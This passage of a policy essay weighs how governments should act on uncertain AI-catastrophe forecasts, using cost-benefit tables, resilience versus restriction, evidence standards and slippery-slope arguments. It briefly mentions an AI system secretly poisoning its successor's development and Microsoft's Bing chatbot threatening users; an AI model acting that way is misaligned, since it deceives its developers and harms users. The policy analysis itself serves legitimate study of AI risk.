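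Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been settled. One was whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

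Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it by more. This is a reason to give less weight to their median extinction forecast of 0.38%, to the extent that it came from expecting slow progress. But four related questions are a small sample, and all of them were about the start of the chain. A superforecaster could have been wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that people would shut down a dangerous system in time.

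Future tournaments could include questions about the intermediate steps in the chain. For example, Chan and colleagues fear that an AI system might secretly "poison" the development of its successor. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a major company will report a confirmed case by the end of next year, and how many days the company will take to notice it.

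## When does a cascade forecast justify intervention?

A forecast supports an action only through what the action would change. If a flood is certain to reach a town, that is a good reason to move people out, but no reason to build a wall that the water will go over. A government that expects a cascade therefore also has to estimate how much of the risk its measure would remove:

value of a measure = loss × probability of the loss × share of the risk removed

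Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack could cause a financial crisis costing $500 billion, and a measure would cut the probability of that crisis by a quarter. The measure is worth $12.5 billion if the probability is 10%, $2.5 billion if it is 2%, and $0.25 billion if it is 0.2%. When nobody can settle which probability is right, officials can calculate how likely the crisis would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost.

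| Cost of the measure | Probability at which it breaks even | Worth it at 10%? | At 2%? | At 0.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | 0.08% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1bn | 0.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| $10bn | 8% | Yes | No | No |

Any measure that costs less than $0.25 billion is justified at every probability in the range, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree to adopt it.

For comparison, a bill in the US House of Representatives would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to test AI systems and monitor the industry, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If the centre cut the risk over those three years by a quarter, which is a lot to expect from a testing centre, the $300 million would pay off at any probability above 0.24%. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth, the crisis would have to be at least 6% likely. An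 error in the share of risk removed matters as much as an error in the probability, though people argue about it far less.

Requiring a measure to be worth its cost at every plausible probability is a strict test. A government that thought 10%, 2% and 0.2% equally plausible should use their mean, about 4%, which makes the measure worth about $5 billion. It would then be right to spend $4 billion, even though the measure would be worth less than that at 2% or 0.2%. The strict test is more useful when nobody trusts the weights given to the probabilities, as with AI catastrophe, where estimates differ a hundredfold.

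### Where to break the chain

Officials can try to prevent the trigger, break a middle link or prepare to recover. Suppose a cyberattack, a faulty update and a fire each have a 2% chance of destroying a payment company's records this year. Keeping attackers out helps only against the cyberattack. Dividing the network so that damage in one part can't reach the rest helps against both the cyberattack and the faulty update. Keeping a clean copy of the records elsewhere helps against all three. If each measure halves the risks it covers, and the chances are small enough to add together, the total risk falls from 6% to 5% with the first measure, 4% with the second or 3% with the third.

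| Measure | Where it acts | Risk removed if the forecasts are right | Risk removed if the cyberattack forecast is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep attackers out | Trigger | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points |
| Divide the network | Middle link | 2 points | 1.1 points |
| Keep a clean copy | Recovery | 3 points | 2.1 points |

The mistaken forecast removes 90% of the value of keeping attackers out, but only 30% of the value of the clean copy. Measures that stop many chains depend least on any one forecast, because the other chains remain if that forecast is wrong. The copy would be worth having even if van Eeten and colleagues are right that there is little case for more intrusive oversight of infrastructure.

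In practice, measures are seldom equally effective, and a backup that runs the same faulty software may fail along with the original. Preventing the first failure is better when failures spread faster than people can respond, as they did in the last minutes of the 2003 blackout. It may also be the only choice when nobody would be left to recover.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One leaked model or cheaper training method could defeat such limits. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For example, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information to make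 a biological weapon, so a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop attackers whether their information came from a chatbot or a textbook.

They describe most of their proposals as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. But they concede that others, such as encouraging open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that takes Carlsmith's chain at all seriously can't treat those proposals as safe under every forecast.

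### When waiting is worth it

Waiting has value when better evidence might change the decision. Suppose the measure costs $5 billion, and the government thinks the probability of the crisis is equally likely to be 10% or 0.2%. The measure is worth $6.4 billion on average, so acting now has an expected gain of about $1.4 billion. If a year of research would show which probability is right, the government could wait and pay only if the probability is 10%, for an expected gain of $3.75 billion. Waiting is therefore worth about $2.4 billion more, provided that the measure would work just as well a year later.

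Waiting a year loses some of the measure's benefit if the crisis could strike during that year or the measure takes years to put in place. In this example, waiting becomes the worse choice once the delay removes more than 38% of the benefit. Irreversible harm can remove the value of waiting, because the government can't use what it learns after the harm is done. Waiting also has no value if the research won't reveal anything.

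A measure can be irreversible too, which is a reason to wait before adopting it. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule next year, but companies that closed under a ban may never reopen.

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against potentially catastrophic risks before the science is certain. It is most persuasive when the harm would be permanent and the measure would be easy to undo. It is less helpful when both acting and waiting could do permanent harm. Winter and Bullock also object in *Radical Optionality* that the principle gives officials little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risk.

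They recommend that governments prepare to regulate AI before deciding how strictly to do so. Governments would hire experts, gain powers to collect information, give whistleblowers a secure channel and build the capacity to test models before release. Such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence may be unable to act on it when it comes.

Winter and Bullock expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible. That is plausible for a whistleblower channel, but less so for mandatory testing, which is also on their list. They go too far in claiming that, with stakes this high, virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds is worth the burden. A large enough loss in the formula can justify almost any measure, including two that work against each other. Officials also often can't tell whether a measure improves or worsens the odds.

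### How much evidence should a government demand?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can delay the rules that would produce the evidence.

The first reason Casper and his co-authors give is that AI companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and his co-authors add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

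Their solution relies on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering the largest models, reporting serious incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. By their count, the United States had fully met one of the 15 in February 2025.

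The work Casper and his co-authors criticized included a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper's group called the article's recommendations unworkably vague and complained that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies.

In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others published a more detailed position, along with a list of several authors' company ties. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They called for policies that generate evidence, such as encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and protecting outside researchers from legal action. They also pointed to "if-then" plans, in which a government decides in advance what it will do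 if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when that evidence will arrive may still agree on the response.

The two groups therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and their remaining dispute is mainly about burdensome restrictions. Bommasani's side can reply that a restriction imposes burdens from the first day, and that without evidence nobody knows which restriction would help. Casper's side can reply that companies hold much of the evidence, and that some sceptics may not be convinced of an unprecedented harm until it happens. Both replies are good, and together they support collecting evidence now and deciding in advance how much would be enough, with a lower bar for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

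Kapoor and Narayanan, who belongs to Bommasani's group, would hold some measures to a higher standard than a cost-benefit calculation. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process.

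The best argument against relying on resilience is that governments may never pay for it. Schools, hospitals, power companies and many agencies would all have to improve their defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the US government is bad at coordinating work like this. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier. They answer that restrictions gain only a few months, because rivals and open-weight models soon catch up, so society will need the defences anyway. But a few months can help if defenders use them to prepare, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the case of testing before release. A government that delays a model could publish a list of the defences it expects people to finish in the meantime.

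### The chain that starts with regulation

Opponents of AI regulation also have a cascade forecast, in which regulation slows American companies, rivals take the lead and national security suffers. Donald Trump set out much of this forecast in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that to win a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He also ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In recommendations to Congress in March 2026, the White House cautioned against vague standards, open-ended liability and fragmented state rules, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026).

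For the first link, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also about how fast businesses adopt AI, whereas the next link is about how fast leading companies improve it.

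Rules also differ greatly in cost. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports an argument by CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, that inconsistent state laws hit small businesses hardest. This is plausible, since a small company can't afford lawyers in every state. But it is a poor argument against the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations, far beyond a small company's means. Clear rules can even speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose use grew rapidly after American regulators set clear requirements in 2016.

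For the second link, former White House "AI czar" David Sacks warned in June 2026 that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Suppose the two countries would otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Effect of the rule on American progress | Time until a lead of six to nine months is gone |
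|---|---|
| One delay of a month | Never, but the lead shrinks by a month |
| 10% slower | 5 to 7.5 years |
| 50% slower | 12 to 18 months |
| Complete halt | 6 to 9 months |

The forecast is therefore a serious objection to the United States halting alone, but a weak one to a month of testing. The advocacy group Irreplaceable is in fact campaigning to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The table may overstate the danger if Chinese companies learn from American models, since they would slow down too. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small early loss could grow, and the table may understate the danger.

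The third link has the least support. Trump's order asserts that leadership in AI promotes national security but doesn't explain how losing it would cause harm. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a better reason, which is that the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. If a rival's model were the first to find a serious flaw in American software, even a few months' lead could matter. The outcome would also depend on how fast American companies repaired the flaw and whether the rival had stolen the model from one of them. Rules requiring better security would make theft harder, so some regulation could protect the American lead.

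None of these advocates puts a probability on the whole chain. The chain does badly on the checklist for cascade forecasts, much like the one from automated research to catastrophe, because nobody has counted comparable cases and the system is changing quickly. It still matters, because it could offset a rule's benefit. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of the $500 billion financial crisis from 2% to 1.5% but raises the chance of an equally costly security failure from 2% to 2.5%. The two changes cancel out, so the rule has no expected benefit even before counting its own cost. Keeping a clean copy of a bank's records doesn't slow AI companies, so it remains useful whichever chain is more likely.

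Blocking regulation can also limit later choices. According to Keith, the bill in Congress would override some state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If a new danger appeared in the first year, states might be unable to respond for another two years. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

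### When do slippery slopes slip?

People also oppose small rules because they expect larger ones to follow. This too is a cascade forecast, with political decisions as its links. The law professor Eugene Volokh studied such arguments in "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003). He thinks people are too quick either to accept them or to dismiss them as fallacies. He thinks we should instead ask how the first decision would make the second more likely, which could happen in several ways.

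One way a first step can lead to a second is by making it easier. *Slippery Slope June*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, considers the claim that gun registration might lead to confiscation, because the police could use a register to find the guns. A register of frontier AI models would do much less to make a ban easier, because only a few companies build them, in huge data centres that are hard to hide.

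People who opposed a law may still want it strictly enforced once it exists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) gives the example of a ban on marijuana. Some voters would prefer to keep the drug legal, but if the government bans it, they would rather see harsh enforcement than a law that everyone ignores. Their votes could turn a mild ban into a severe one that most people would have rejected at the start.

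This mechanism fits limits on open-weight models better than it fits reporting rules. If people can easily copy a forbidden model, the government has to give up or enforce the limit more harshly. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a slide from modest controls to government approval of every release, and ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. The history they cite is mixed. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. Terrorism after the invention of dynamite, however, led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

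Casper and his co-authors reply that if reporting rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the reports persuaded legislators that stricter rules were needed. That would be a good outcome if the reports were accurate. This argument is less reassuring about slippery slopes that work through enforcement or administrative convenience, because legislators may then go further without learning anything new about the danger.

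Fear of a slippery slope can block a good measure. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh calls this a slippery slope inefficiency and suggests that legislators can sometimes avoid it by combining proposals. A company might accept federal audits, for example, if the same law prevented states from adding stricter ones. The original FRONTIER Act offered something like that exchange. The revised version leaves states free to respond to new dangers, but it removes the barrier to stricter state rules that might have reassured companies worried about a slippery slope.

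Volokh also describes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who in 1993 denied that there was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, saying the concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. Her commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. The story shows that such denials can be wrong, but it was chosen because a ban followed, and growing public hostility to smoking could have produced both the rule on machines and the ban. A better way to test whether AI reporting rules lead to bans would be to count how many reporting rules in other industries led to bans within ten years and how many stayed as they were.
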